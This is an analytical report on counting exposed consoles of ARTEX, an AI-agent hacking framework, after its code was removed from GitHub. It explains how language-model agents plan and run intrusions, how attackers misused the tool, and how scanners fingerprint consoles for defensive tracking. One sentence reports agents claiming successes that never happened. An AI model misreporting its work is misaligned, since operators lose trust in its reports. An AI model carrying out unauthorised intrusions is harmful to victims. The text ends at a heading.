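# The count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles after the code was removed from GitHub

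## ARTEX, its web console and the removal from GitHub

ARTEX is an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests. Its developer removed the code from GitHub on October 8, 2026. Using stored internet scans from June 1 to November 24, 2026, the security company Intezer counted 8,427 addresses showing ARTEX's control page, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) brought the count to a wider public on December 4.

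A penetration test is an attempt to break into a computer system with the owner's permission, to find its weak points before a criminal does. The same steps without permission are an intrusion, and attackers have also used ARTEX for this. GitHub is a website where programmers publish code and work on it together. "Open source" means anyone may read, copy and change the code. The control page, or console, is the web page from which a person directs an ARTEX installation. A console is exposed if anyone on the public internet can reach it, even if a stranger sees only a login form.

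About nine in ten of the addresses therefore date from the last seven weeks of a nearly six-month period. Determining whether the removal had anything to do with that requires knowing what the scans can detect and the order of events.

### Addresses, ports and scans

A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers. People often rent one from a hosting company, by the month or even by the hour. Other computers reach it through its IP address, a number that works roughly like a street address. IPv4, the older form of these addresses, allows about 4.3 billion of them. An IP address is not tied to a person and often does not stay with one machine for long. A hosting company can give a departing customer's address to a new customer, and one customer can hold hundreds of addresses at once.

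Several programs can share the same address, each identified by a port number from 1 to 65,535. Ordinary websites use ports 80 and 443, and ARTEX's console uses 8787 unless the person installing it picks another.

Internet-wide scanners send connection requests to all four billion IPv4 addresses on chosen ports, note which ones respond, and keep a copy of each response. Trying every port at every address would take about 281 trillion attempts, so scanners check some ports far more often than others. Several companies repeat these scans all year and sell access to the results. Researchers can search the stored responses, or crawl data, for software that nobody had heard of at the time of the scan. Intezer did this with crawl data from a company called Validin. The date attached to a console in such data is the date of the scan, so the console itself may be older.

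### How ARTEX is built

*ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) describes ARTEX as a program written in Go with a built-in web console. The console uses Next.js, a common toolkit for making interactive web pages. Because the console's files are built into the program, everyone who installs ARTEX also gets the console, which is the same in every copy of a given build.

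*ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, gives the fullest account of how ARTEX works behind its console. A human operator enters a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The framework records what they find in a shared graph.

An agent, in this sense, is a language model running in a loop. The model receives a description of the situation and chooses an action, usually a tool to run. Software runs the tool and feeds the output back to the model, which chooses again. Most of the tools are not new. Talos names nmap and nuclei among the free programs that such frameworks rely on; nmap lists the ports on which a machine responds, and nuclei checks a machine for known weaknesses. Professional testers have run both by hand for years. The framework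 takes over the tester's job of reading one program's output and deciding what to try next.

The shared graph lets the separate workers act as a team. It links records of the target's assets, the findings so far and the state of each task. A language model can work only with the text it is given, so a long job needs memory outside the model. A worker that starts in the third hour can use the graph to build on a discovery another worker made in the first.

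ARTEX has no language model of its own. The operator connects one "from Anthropic, DeepSeek, or whoever", as Cox (2026) puts it in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*. The code on GitHub was the scaffolding around that model, so removing it did not affect the supply of models. Operators can also add any tool server that follows the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting language models to outside tools, which ARTEX supports.

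Poireault calls ARTEX a command-and-control platform, while Talos stresses that it comes without any traditional command-and-control framework. Both descriptions are correct because they use the term differently. Security researchers normally use it for software that keeps control of machines an attacker has already broken into. ARTEX's console commands the AI agents, and operators who also want to control compromised machines this way have to install other software. Talos has seen several do so, with VShell and AdaptixC2 running alongside ARTEX.

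Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), whose researchers observed attackers' activity from inside the attackers' own consoles, found that operators set an objective and left the agents to pursue it. Cox cites the FBI as saying that a complete intrusion can take a few hours. According to Poireault, Check Point put the cost of large-scale attacks at just a few hundred dollars. Its researchers also saw the agents fail and report successes that had never happened, so operators still have to check the results.

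### Why there is a console to find

Operators must host the ARTEX console themselves, on a server they own, rent or have otherwise obtained, according to The Hacker News. No company runs ARTEX as a service with accounts and a customer list. A rented server suits the console better than a laptop because it stays on and has its own address, and the agents may work for hours while the operator may want to check on them from elsewhere. The framework runs entirely on the operator's side, so an investigator will not find a copy of ARTEX on a victim's machine, and the console is the part visible from outside.

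This follows from the developer's design choices, which other frameworks don't all share. Talos describes one, Hephaestus, that runs from the command line and receives commands through the messaging service Telegram, so it has no control page for a scanner to find. PentAGI does have a web interface, and Talos found more than 700 reachable instances of it. A count of consoles can therefore give a rough measure of ARTEX and PentAGI but would miss Hephaestus, however many people use it.

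ARTEX operators do not have to expose the console to the internet. Server software in general can be set to answer only requests from the same machine. A firewall can also restrict access to a single outside address, or the server can sit inside a private network. In each case the operator can still use the console, but a scanner cannot find it. The 8,427 addresses are therefore those where nobody took such a precaution, and the number of consoles behind firewalls is unknown.

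Exposure is also poor evidence of bad intent. If a security consultant installs ARTEX on a rented server to try it out and forgets to restrict access, the console will look the same in crawl data as a thief's. The Hacker News acknowledges that many of the consoles belong to researchers and to red teams, groups that attack an organisation at its request.

### From publication to removal

The developer goes by Autumn-27 and, as Cox notes, writes in Chinese. The person or people behind the pseudonym also maintain ScopeSentry, an older type of security tool that finds an organisation's internet-facing systems and checks them for weaknesses. Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, and Talos says it was intended for authorised testing.

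In Poireault's chronology, the first report to publicly link ARTEX to an attack was *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on October 7 by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike had found infrastructure from a campaign that began in late September and ended in stolen data. By the next morning in Asia, the story had reached the general press. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) described ARTEX as a Chinese-developed AI agent tool.

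On October 8 the developer withdrew the code. Cox quotes a message on Autumn-27's GitHub page, presented as a formal statement by the creator of ARTEX. In it, the developer wrote that the tool had "recently been misused by malicious actors to carry out cyberattacks", denied any association with the attacks, and called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent". ARTEX would become closed-source, and the developer would no longer update it. The statement leaves unclear whether Autumn-27 planned to continue with a private version or stop altogether.

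CrowdStrike's report may have led to the removal, which came one day later, and the complaint in the statement fits that explanation. But the passages Cox quotes don't mention a report or a victim, and the developer could have heard of the misuse in some other way.

When the code was removed from GitHub on October 8, the public knew of ARTEX as a tool in a bank-hacking case. It became known as a tool of several criminal and state-aligned groups afterwards, during the same weeks in which most of the consoles appeared. The Hacker News says the removal came after security companies "had already tied" ARTEX to "state-aligned intrusions", but Poireault's dates do not support this. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that its attacker was financially motivated, and Microsoft linked ARTEX to a group aligned with the Chinese state later in October. Poireault gives widespread abuse as the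 reason for the removal, although his own list has only one public case from before it.

The Hacker News also writes that pulling the code "was supposed to slow it down". The developer may well have hoped so, but the quoted parts of the statement are about distance and responsibility, and Cox reports no prediction from the developer about how many people would keep using ARTEX.

The developer had limited power to withdraw ARTEX. A fork is a copy of a software project that others can change and publish, under the same name or a new one. On GitHub, a fork sits in the account of the person who made it and remains there when the owner of a public project deletes the original. The developer also could not delete copies on private disks. An open-source licence normally continues to cover versions already released under it, so closing the source affects only later work. Servers already running ARTEX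 did not need the GitHub page to keep running. The removal took away the official source of the code and the prospect of fixes and new features from its author, but an English translation was on GitHub the same day.

### From the removal to the count

Security companies published most of what they know about ARTEX after its code was removed from GitHub. Google had written in September that the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from prompting a language model to having agents do the work. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), by Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response arm Mandiant, followed on October 30 as a remediation guide for organisations facing intrusions by ARTEX and similar frameworks. On November 4, India's national computer emergency team warned financial and cryptocurrency organisations about a group that used ARTEX among other AI tools.

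The first two counts were both published on November 5. Lake (2026) reported 1,465 hosts (machines seen by the scanner) with exposed instances in *ARTEX*, a post for the scanning company Censys, and Check Point reported 1,608 live instances. The FBI issued its own warning later in November. *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) reports from the alert that forks and a paid edition were still in use, although the tool had been officially unavailable for more than a month.

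Intezer's figure of 8,427, reported a month after those first counts, is more than five times as large as either. Most of the gap may come from the counting method rather than growth. Censys's count and Check Point's live figure cover consoles reachable at about one date, whereas Intezer counted every address where a console had appeared since June 1, including consoles long offline. About 4,200 were online in the final week of Intezer's data, and this figure is the one comparable to the two from early November.

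## How a scanner recognises an ARTEX console

Researchers find ARTEX consoles in crawl data by searching for something that only ARTEX sends. It sends several recognisable things, and searching for each one finds a different set of servers, which is partly why the published counts differ.

### What "exposed" means

A scanner classes a console as exposed if it can connect without credentials and receive any part of the console's web page. The result applies only to the port scanned and the time of the scan. The scanner does not test whether a stranger who reaches the page could give the agents orders, or whether the operator has ever attacked anyone.

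Two other programs show how much the login matters. Censys' *AdaptixC2* (2026) examines control software that some ARTEX operators run alongside ARTEX. By default, an AdaptixC2 server includes its name in its reply to any request it does not recognise, so a scanner can identify it on first contact. But the more than 50 functions that return data all require a valid login token, so strangers who find the server cannot use it if the operator has set the password properly. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that Clawdbot, a self-hosted AI assistant, had login off by default on its gateway until late January 2026. Anyone who could reach a gateway left on those settings could also use it.

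The features that scanners look for do not show whether an ARTEX console requires a password. A Go program with a built-in Next.js console normally sends every visitor the same page files and checks who the visitor is only when the page requests the tasks and findings. If ARTEX works this way, its icon, title and scripts are the same with or without a password. To find out whether a console requires one, a researcher would have to request the operator's data from someone else's server, which may be a crime in many countries.

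A stored web page is even weaker evidence of an attack. Censys makes this point about groups of similar AdaptixC2 servers, whose shared layout reflects how somebody built them, not what they were for. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* conflates exposure, open access and attack when its headline adds that the copies were there "for anyone to use in further attacks". "Leaked" is also wrong, because the developer had published the code openly.

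### The claim about passwords

According to Alum (2026), TechCrunch reported on November 6 that more than 800 ARTEX deployments were reachable without a password. Alum disputes that claim in *Artex AI attack consoles*, a post for the security company Suriq. TechCrunch was covering a Censys post from the day before. As Alum reads that post, Censys says only that the console does not need to be public and that these consoles are, and it describes no way around the login and no default credentials.

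The Ukrainian site InternetUA published an article on November 9 with TechCrunch's picture and links to its stories. The article repeats the password claim and attributes it to the Censys post, so the disagreement is over what that post says. Other accounts of the post support Alum's reading. Poireault writes of hosts "exposing an ARTEX console to the public internet" and does not mention passwords. Lake's summary of the post refers to "exposed instances". Even in InternetUA's version, Silas Cutler, the Censys researcher behind the findings, is puzzled about why hundreds of consoles face the internet when the software does not require it.

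The figure of "more than 800" almost certainly comes from Censys's count of 1,465 hosts. About 650 of those hosts sat in two blocks of identically configured servers, and leaving them out gives roughly 815 distinct-looking deployments. Censys reached that figure by excluding look-alike servers, without testing logins. It would also be a count of open consoles only if every one of those deployments lacked a password and Censys had checked them all.

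TechCrunch's version is therefore probably a misreading. Nobody has published a count of ARTEX consoles that work without a password, though some may well exist. Check Point's researchers watched attackers from inside the attackers' own consoles, so outsiders can get into at least a few, through a missing login or some other route. Someone who finds an open console could direct the owner's agents at a new target, and the owner would pay for the language model. If the console requires a password they don't have, they learn only that ARTEX runs at that address.

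### The favicon

Intezer recognised ARTEX consoles by their favicon, the small icon a website sends for the browser tab. Scanning companies reduce each icon file to a hash, a short number computed from the file's bytes by a fixed procedure, because comparing the images themselves across a huge store of responses would be slow. Identical files always produce the same hash, and different files almost never share one.

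A simplified hash function shows the principle. It starts from zero and, for each byte in the file, multiplies the running total by 31, adds the byte and keeps only the last four digits. For an icon of four bytes, 12, 200, 7 and 45, the running totals are 12, 572, 7739 and 9954, so the hash is 9954. If one pixel is slightly brighter, so that the second byte is 201, the totals are 12, 573, 7770 and 0915. The two icons would look the same in a browser tab, but a search for 9954 will not find the second.

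Real recipes mix the bytes more thoroughly and have many more possible results. One common in internet scanning produces a 32-bit number, which can take about 4.3 billion values. If the stored data held a million different icons besides ARTEX's, the chance that any of them had the same hash as ARTEX's by accident would be about 1 in 4,300. So two servers that share a hash are almost certainly sending the same file.

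The search takes seconds. A researcher gets the icon from a known copy of ARTEX, computes its hash and looks that up in the scanning company's database, which returns the matching addresses, ports and dates.

People who rename a program often keep its icon, so the icon can be more useful than the name for finding copies. The Hacker News reports that every build of ARTEX has the same favicon, including the English translation and the renamed forks ScopeWeaver and ARTEX-Pro. A search by name would need a separate entry for each of these, and the searcher would first have to know that the fork existed.

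"Every build" can only mean every build that somebody has examined. A favicon search returns only consoles with that favicon, so it cannot be used to count consoles with a different one. Finding those requires searching by another feature or examining the code of each fork. 최 (2026), in *원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산*, a report for South Korea's Financial News, put the number of copies and variants at 50 or more by October 21, and warned that anyone could modify the source code and redistribute it as a new program. The Hacker News cites an analysis by the security company ReversingLabs of 184 operators' builds from 11 forks. A fork whose author wants to avoid scans is the most likely to have a new icon and the least likely to have been collected by researchers.

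A scanner can also miss a console that still has its icon. The scanner has to request the icon file, usually in a separate request after the page. Some operators put a web server in front of the console and set it to show the console only to visitors who use the right domain name. A scanner that connects by IP address gets a blank or unrelated page instead.

### The title, the script files, the port and the certificate

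The page title is the text in the browser tab, next to the icon. It is the easiest feature to search for and among the easiest to change. According to Alum, Censys found renamed and localised consoles, including one titled "ARTEX MX". A search for titles containing the word ARTEX would find that console, but it would also return the website of any business called Artex. A search for the exact original title would miss "ARTEX MX", and neither search would find a console titled only "ScopeWeaver". The Hacker News gives the interface language only for consoles "with a readable title", which implies that Intezer's favicon search also found some without one.

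The Next.js files are more specific. The Next.js toolkit splits a site's scripts into many small files and normally gives them names derived from their contents, so a file name points to a particular build of a program. If the author of a fork changes the interface, the file names change and the search misses that fork. A researcher can search instead for the folder structure that all Next.js sites share, but this will also match a vast number of ordinary websites. Censys combined the script files with the page title, which makes false matches less likely because few unrelated Next.js sites would have ARTEX in their title, and a company called Artex is unlikely to use ARTEX's scripts.

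ARTEX's default port, 8787, is useful mainly as a place to start looking. About three-quarters of the consoles in Intezer's data used it, so scanning only that port would have missed about 2,100 of the 8,427 addresses. The true share on other ports may be larger, because scanners check unusual ports less often and some consoles there will have appeared and disappeared between scans. The default port accounts for a much smaller share of AdaptixC2 hits. Censys lists 46 on that program's default port, 15 on a second common port and more than 50 across various ports that operators chose themselves.

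An open port 8787 is not enough to identify an ARTEX console. RStudio Server, which statisticians use to run analyses through a browser, has the same default port, as does the dashboard of Dask, a Python tool for large computations. A count of every host with that port open would include many university research servers.

The last feature is the TLS certificate. TLS is the encryption behind "https" addresses, and a server that uses it presents a certificate naming its owner and the issuer who vouches for it. A few large organisations issue most public websites' certificates. But software can also sign its own certificate and put any text in the issuer field, and some ARTEX servers have certificates with "ARTEX" in that field. A search for that word misses every console that uses no encryption or has an ordinary certificate. It would also wrongly match the machines of any firm named Artex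 that issues its own certificates.

Certificates are better for linking servers to the same operator than for finding them. Censys identified groups of AdaptixC2 servers on neighbouring addresses that all had the certificate a common encryption program produces when the user accepts every default. That certificate can't identify AdaptixC2 on its own, because people who don't use AdaptixC2 accept the same defaults. But when eight or more AdaptixC2 servers at one hosting company had it, Censys took this as a sign that a single operator had set them all up.

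### One tool, three results

Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, searched for ARTEX in three ways after the South Korean bank intrusions. According to Alum, it found about 1,300 consoles by page title and 1,303 hosts by its own malware tag, the label it gives servers it has classified. A search for "ARTEX" as the certificate issuer found 19. The certificate search alone would have made ARTEX look rare, because it found less than 2% as many servers as the tag search.

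The agreement between the first two results is less reassuring than it looks. If Hunt.io bases its malware tag largely on the page title, both searches rely mainly on the same evidence. Similar totals also don't prove that the lists contain the same servers, since two lists of 1,300 could share nearly all their entries or only half of them.

Hunt.io's title search found fewer consoles than Censys' search by title and script files together. If Censys had required both features on every server, its total should have been smaller, other things being equal. Censys may have accepted either feature, covered more ports or searched later. Alum calls the spread between the teams an artefact of method, which is a fair explanation for the 19. The gap between 1,300 and 1,465 is small enough that a few days' growth or a slightly different list of ports could explain it.

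*Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives a third total. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, found about 4,200 exposed instances of AI hacking tools worldwide. This is easy to confuse with Intezer's count of about 4,200 consoles online in its final week, but Intezer's count covers only ARTEX, while Shadowserver's covers AI hacking tools as a class. If that class includes ARTEX and its competitors, Shadowserver found fewer ARTEX consoles than Intezer did at around the same time, and the matching totals are a coincidence.

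### Matches from before ARTEX was public

Intezer's data offer a good test of the favicon method because they start on June 1, almost eight weeks before ARTEX appeared on GitHub on July 26. Any server that sent the icon between those dates was either running something else or belonged to someone with early access, most likely the developer. A handful of matches in July would mean little, but hundreds in early June would mean that ARTEX shares its icon with older software.

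The Next.js starter template comes with an icon, and websites whose programmers forget to replace it all have the same one. If ARTEX had kept that icon, the search would also have returned many unrelated websites.

The Hacker News gives no separate figure for the weeks before July 26, but its other numbers limit the likely error from older software with the same icon. Of the 8,427 addresses, 7,596 first appeared after the removal, which leaves 831 from June 1 to October 8. Older software would have shown up mostly in the first weeks of scanning, and so among those 831. Even if all of them were mistakes, they would be less than 10% of the total, and many must be real, since ARTEX had been available for more than ten of those weeks.

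The August figures suggest a smaller error. Fewer than 10 new consoles a week appeared that month, including real ones. At that rate, unrelated servers with the same icon would number at most about 250 after 25 weeks, or 3% of the total. This assumes a steady rate, which is reasonable because users of unrelated software had no reason to install more of it when ARTEX made the news.

### Decoys and altered icons

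The test above cannot catch decoys, because researchers often set them up in response to news. A decoy, or honeypot, is a server made to look like a real target so that a researcher can record who attacks it. Fogel and Cohen built one that imitated a Clawdbot gateway, on the port that Clawdbot uses. The first probes arrived within minutes, and within hours attackers were sending exploits designed for Clawdbot's protocol. An ARTEX decoy would have to send ARTEX's icon or title to attract people who search for them. Intezer and Hunt.io searched for the same features, so a more convincing decoy would be more certain to be counted. Most ARTEX decoys would also date from after October 7, when CrowdStrike's report made ARTEX worth imitating, and so would add to the apparent growth after the removal.

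A scanner can expose a decoy by sending a request that only the real program handles correctly. Censys describes such a check for a part of AdaptixC2 that communicates through DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses. This part replies "OK" to any short query, and a search for that reply returns around 30 hosts, most of them legitimate DNS servers that give the same answer. But a real AdaptixC2 server gives a distinctive reply to a query in the format its implants use.

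The check works only on a server that is still running. Crawl data contain only the replies to requests the scanner sent at the time, and a machine that went offline in October can't answer a new one. A researcher can also install the real ARTEX as a decoy, leave it idle and record who connects. The decoy would pass any test of the software and should be counted as an ARTEX console, but not as evidence that somebody is using ARTEX.

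Altered icons cause the opposite error, because the favicon method misses consoles that use them. The AdaptixC2 study suggests a remedy. Some operators had removed the program's name from the part of the reply that scanners check first but had left its standard error page in place, so Censys found them by searching for that page's wording. A scanner could similarly search for ARTEX's script files and count the servers that send a different icon. That count would be a minimum for what the favicon method misses, because a fork with both new scripts and a new icon would escape both searches.

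The published counts miss renamed consoles but include decoys and unrelated servers. Neither error has been measured, so the number of genuine consoles reachable from the internet could be somewhat above or below any of the counts. Alum treats them all as floors because they miss renamed consoles, which would be correct if that were the only error.

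## How the 8,427 consoles were counted

Intezer relied on Validin's crawl data and did no scanning itself. People who track attackers mostly use such data to follow one group at a time. *Threat Hunting Power Up*, from the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, presents a tool for this that lets analysts use Validin's data to link servers that share a trait, such as a favicon hash. Intezer used the same kind of lookup to count every ARTEX console it could find, whoever ran it.

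### From crawl records to totals

Going by The Hacker News's brief description, Intezer took the crawl data for the 177 days from June 1 to November 24 and kept every response with ARTEX's favicon. It then counted each IP address once, however many times a console was seen there. The earliest and latest sightings give the first-seen and last-seen dates, and the published lifespans are presumably the difference between them.

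An invented example with three addresses shows what this procedure keeps and what it loses.

| Address | Days on which the crawler found a console | First seen | Last seen | Recorded life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | October 1, 4 and 10 | October 1 | October 10 | 9 days |
| B | October 12 and November 20 | October 12 | November 20 | 39 days |
| C | November 23 | November 23 | November 23 | 0 days |

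The total is three addresses, one from before the removal and two from after it. The recorded lifetimes are less certain. One operator may have kept a console running at address B for the whole 39 days, or two customers of the same hosting company may each have run one there for a weekend. The operator at C may have installed ARTEX the day before and kept it running until Christmas, but the data end on November 24.

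The procedure found 8,427 addresses in the real records, of which 7,596 (90%) were first seen after the removal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. These figures are consistent, since 7,596 addresses in the 47 days from October 9 to November 24 average about 162 a day, or 1,130 a week, near the middle of the reported range. After the removal, the total grew by about the same amount each week and did not keep doubling.

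About 4,200 consoles were online in the final week. The median console stayed reachable for 8 days, and 1,458 stayed reachable for 30 days or more.

### Who published the study

The only byline on the December 4 article is the site's name. The article credits the count to "researchers tracking the framework" and links those words to a post on Intezer's blog. A tag on the link lets Intezer see how many visitors the news site sends.

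Intezer probably supplied the December article. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), published in September, also ran under the site's name alone, and Intezer's research blog lists a post with the same title by Nicole Fishbein, one of the company's researchers. This does not prove that Intezer also supplied the December article, or show whether it paid for either one to appear.

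Intezer sells software to security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for signs of an attack. *Intezer launches custom AI agents for security teams* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Intezer's AI agents investigate every alert and, by the company's own figure, pass fewer than 2% to a person. In August the company added automatic responses, which let customers have the software close an alert or isolate a machine once it has reached a verdict (Lagonsin, 2026, *Intezer adds automated response workflows to AI SOC*).

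The December article's advice suits this business. It argues that lists of attackers' addresses go out of date almost at once and that security teams should look for suspicious behaviour, which a product that investigates alerts can do. The September article reported that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June and that 94.1% of them were noise, which is also a reason to buy software that sorts alerts.

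The commercial interest gives more reason to doubt the advice than the count. Anyone with access to Validin's data and a copy of the icon can repeat the search, and Censys and Check Point had each found well over a thousand consoles a month earlier by their own methods. The article gives both 8,427 and 4,200, but the interest may have influenced which came first, since a company that wants to show how fast a threat is spreading will prefer the larger number.

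### Cumulative and snapshot counts

Intezer's 8,427 is a cumulative count, while the early-November figures from Censys and Check Point are snapshot counts, taken at about one date. The difference between the two kinds of count depends on how quickly consoles come and go. Suppose 100 new consoles appear every week and each runs for one week. After 25 weeks, the cumulative count is 2,500, but a snapshot count is only about 100. If none went offline, both counts would be 2,500.

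A cumulative count also cannot fall. If every ARTEX operator had switched off on November 25, Intezer's total would still be 8,427.

Even the figure of 4,200 covers a whole week, so it can include consoles that were never online at the same time, such as one that ran only on the first day and one that started on the last. If new consoles appeared at the average rate, about 1,130 of the 4,200 were new that week, so at most about 3,100 were online when the week began.

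Intezer's total of 8,427 is much larger than the 1,465 hosts that Lake reported for Censys on November 5, partly because it includes addresses that first appeared after that date. At the average rate, Intezer's cumulative count would have reached about 5,400 by November 5, so the roughly 3,000 later addresses explain a little under half of the difference. Many of the 5,400 would already have gone offline. Of the addresses that Intezer first saw before its final week, about 42% (3,100 of 7,300) were still showing a console in that week. The same share on November 5 would give roughly 2,250 consoles online, about 800 more than Censys found.

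That last gap is the least certain part of the estimate. Consoles were younger on average in early November, so more than 42% may still have been running, which would make the gap larger. Differences in ports, search features and the day of the search could contribute to it.

Snapshots from different companies' databases are not always comparable, because some databases keep entries long after the servers have gone. In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested this on five search engines for internet scans. They drew 10,000 random IP addresses, looked up what each engine listed there, and scanned again to see which services still answered. About 92% of Censys' entries were still accurate, compared with 68% of Shodan's and 10% of ZoomEye's. More than a third of the entries at another engine, Fofa, were duplicates. The researchers work for Censys and were grading its competitors,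 but whichever engine is most accurate, if a database keeps dead entries for months, a search for what is online now returns something closer to a cumulative count.

### How long consoles stay reachable

The median ARTEX console lifetime of 8 days and the 17% of consoles (1,458 of 8,427) that lasted 30 days are both too low, because most of the consoles appeared near the end of the window and the data stop before many of them went offline.

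A console can have a recorded life of 30 days only if the crawler first saw it by October 25, which is 30 days before November 24. The thousands that appeared later should not be in the denominator, because they could not reach 30 days however long they kept running. An estimated 3,600 or so consoles could qualify, made up of all 831 addresses from before the removal and about 2,750 added from October 9 to October 25 (17 days at 162 new addresses a day). The 1,458 that did reach 30 days are about 41% of that total.

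This is an estimate from the published totals, not Intezer's own figure. Its weakest assumption is that new consoles appeared at an even rate. Repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest weekly rates that The Hacker News gives shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption.

| New consoles per week, October 9 to 25 | First seen by October 25 | Share reaching 30 days |
|---|---|---|
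| 900 | about 3,000 | 48% |
| 1,130 (average) | about 3,600 | 41% |
| 1,300 | about 4,000 | 37% |

So the share of consoles that lasted 30 days is probably near 40%, more than twice the result of the simple division. This estimate covers only consoles first seen by late October, and people who installed ARTEX in November may have lost interest sooner or later than earlier installers did. It also mixes installations from before and after the removal. The share among the 2,750 newer consoles could be anywhere from 23% (627 consoles), if all 831 older ones lasted 30 days, to 53%, if none of the older ones did.

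The median needs the same correction. Half of all the addresses, about 4,200, had a recorded life of at least 8 days. But addresses first seen after November 16 could not have reached 8 days, and there were about 1,300 of them if new addresses appeared at the average rate. Of the remaining 7,100 or so, 59% lasted at least 8 days. If 59% of consoles last at least 8 days and about 41% last at least 30, the true median is between 8 and 30 days, perhaps two or three weeks.

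The number of consoles online in the final week supports this. If the true median were 8 days, and half of the remaining consoles went offline every 8 days, about 3,000 would have been online at some point in the final week, given the average rate of new arrivals. The reported figure is about 4,200, so the median must have been longer than 8 days.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which calculates the share of cases under observation that survived each day of age, then multiplies the daily shares together. A console first seen on November 20 and still running on November 24 would count towards the first four days and then leave the calculation, whereas a simple median treats it as having lasted four days. With the first-seen and last-seen dates of all 8,427 addresses, Intezer could calculate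 the whole survival curve this way without assuming an even rate.

Even a perfect calculation would measure only how long a console stayed reachable at one address, which can be much shorter than the time somebody used ARTEX. An operator who moves the same console to a new server every week for five weeks produces five entries, each lasting about a week. If an operator puts a console behind a firewall, its last-seen date will be that day, even though the agents behind the firewall keep working.

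The opposite error is also possible, where two short-lived consoles are mistaken for one long-lived console, as could happen with address B in the invented example. This is most likely at large hosting companies, which reuse addresses quickly, but two ARTEX users would have to get the same address within a few weeks. With a few thousand users among these companies' millions of customers, that should be rare unless one company is especially popular with ARTEX users.

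### Gaps between crawls

A crawler can record a console only on the days it visits. Suppose it visits an address every three days and a console runs there for ten days. The crawler will find the console three or four times, depending on when the console started, so the recorded life, from first sighting to last, will be six or nine days. The average over all possible starting times is seven days, which is three days too short. In general, if a console runs for longer than the gap between visits, its recorded life is too short by one gap on average.

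The crawler misses about two out of three consoles that run for a single day and records a lifetime of zero for the rest. The gaps between crawls lower the median lifetime by shortening every recorded lifetime, but they also raise it by leaving out many of the shortest-lived consoles. The missed consoles also make the total of 8,427 too low.

Scanning companies differ a great deal in how quickly they find a new server. Durumeric and colleagues measured this for Censys and Shodan with 100 decoy servers, which they started at eight-hour intervals on Google's cloud in September 2024. The decoys listened on 12 ports and recorded when each company's scanner first connected. Censys took a median of 5.7 hours and Shodan 60.9 hours. However, Censys took a median of 66 hours to find a web server on port 500, an unusual port for one, and Shodan never found it.

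Neither of these times is for Validin, but delays of this size would have little effect on the ARTEX figures. Recording the first-seen date two or three days late matters for a console that lasted a week, but hardly at all for one that lasted two months.

Consoles on rarely scanned ports are a bigger problem. Censys checks about 200 ports everywhere each day, and 300 ports on known cloud networks, but its sweep of every port at every IPv4 address takes nine months. If only that sweep covers a console's port and the console runs for 8 days, the chance of finding it is about 3%. Censys improves the odds with software that predicts where services are likely to be, and it rechecks each service it finds at least daily. A crawler that works this way usually records the last-seen date to within a day or so, and most of the error is in the first-seen date.

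Late first-seen dates also affect the split at October 8. If an operator set up a console on October 6 and the crawler first reached it on October 9, it counts among the 7,596. The effect can't be very large, though. Suppose the crawler was a full week late with every console, and operators set up as many in the last week before the removal as in an average week after it. About 1,130 addresses would then move to the earlier period, and the later period's share would fall from 90% to 77%. The real error is probably much smaller, because both assumptions are extreme.

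A change in the scanning schedule would be harder to detect. Censys scans the relevant ports more often for several weeks after a serious new vulnerability becomes public. If Validin also scanned port 8787 more often when ARTEX reached the news, its crawler would have begun to catch short-lived consoles like those it had missed in September, and some of the increase in new addresses would come from the more frequent scanning. Validin could settle this by comparing the number of visits its crawler made to port 8787 in September and October.

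### ARTEX and other frameworks

Intezer ran the same favicon search over the same period for four other AI hacking frameworks: PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn and HexStrike AI. ARTEX had the most results "by a wide margin, even though it is the newest," according to The Hacker News.

The four have similar histories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* describes HexStrike AI as a tool for red teams whose agents run more than 150 security programs and turn a vague command into a sequence of technical steps. Attackers soon began using it too. CyberStrikeAI followed a similar course to ARTEX. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), ThreatBook discontinued it after attackers had abused it, and independent forks remain available.

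The June 1 start date makes the comparison uneven. The window covers ARTEX's whole public life, but PentAGI and Cairn were in use before June, and their totals omit any consoles that had gone offline by then. The Hacker News notes that both totals are too low for this reason. But addresses for the older frameworks could accumulate over all 25 weeks of the window, and those for ARTEX over only 17. Comparing the number of consoles online in the final week would avoid both problems.

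Cisco Talos counted more than 700 PentAGI instances that were reachable when it looked. The better comparison is therefore with the 4,200 ARTEX consoles of the final week, about six times as many. Using ARTEX's cumulative total of 8,427 would double the ratio to about twelve.

The search supports the claim that ARTEX has more exposed consoles than any other framework of its kind, but not The Hacker News's conclusion that it is the most widely deployed. If nine in ten ARTEX users left the console open to the internet and only one in ten PentAGI users did, equal numbers of users would produce nine times as many visible ARTEX consoles. Differences in the frameworks' installation instructions and default settings could easily create such a gap, because many people never change the defaults.

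## Addresses, deployments and operators

Intezer's total of 8,427 is a count of IP addresses. The number of servers, deployments or operators behind those addresses could be much smaller or, in some situations, larger. A server here means one physical or virtual machine. A deployment is one installation of ARTEX, or one batch of identically built installations, however many addresses it uses. An operator is the person or group that controls a deployment.

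### Three invented cases

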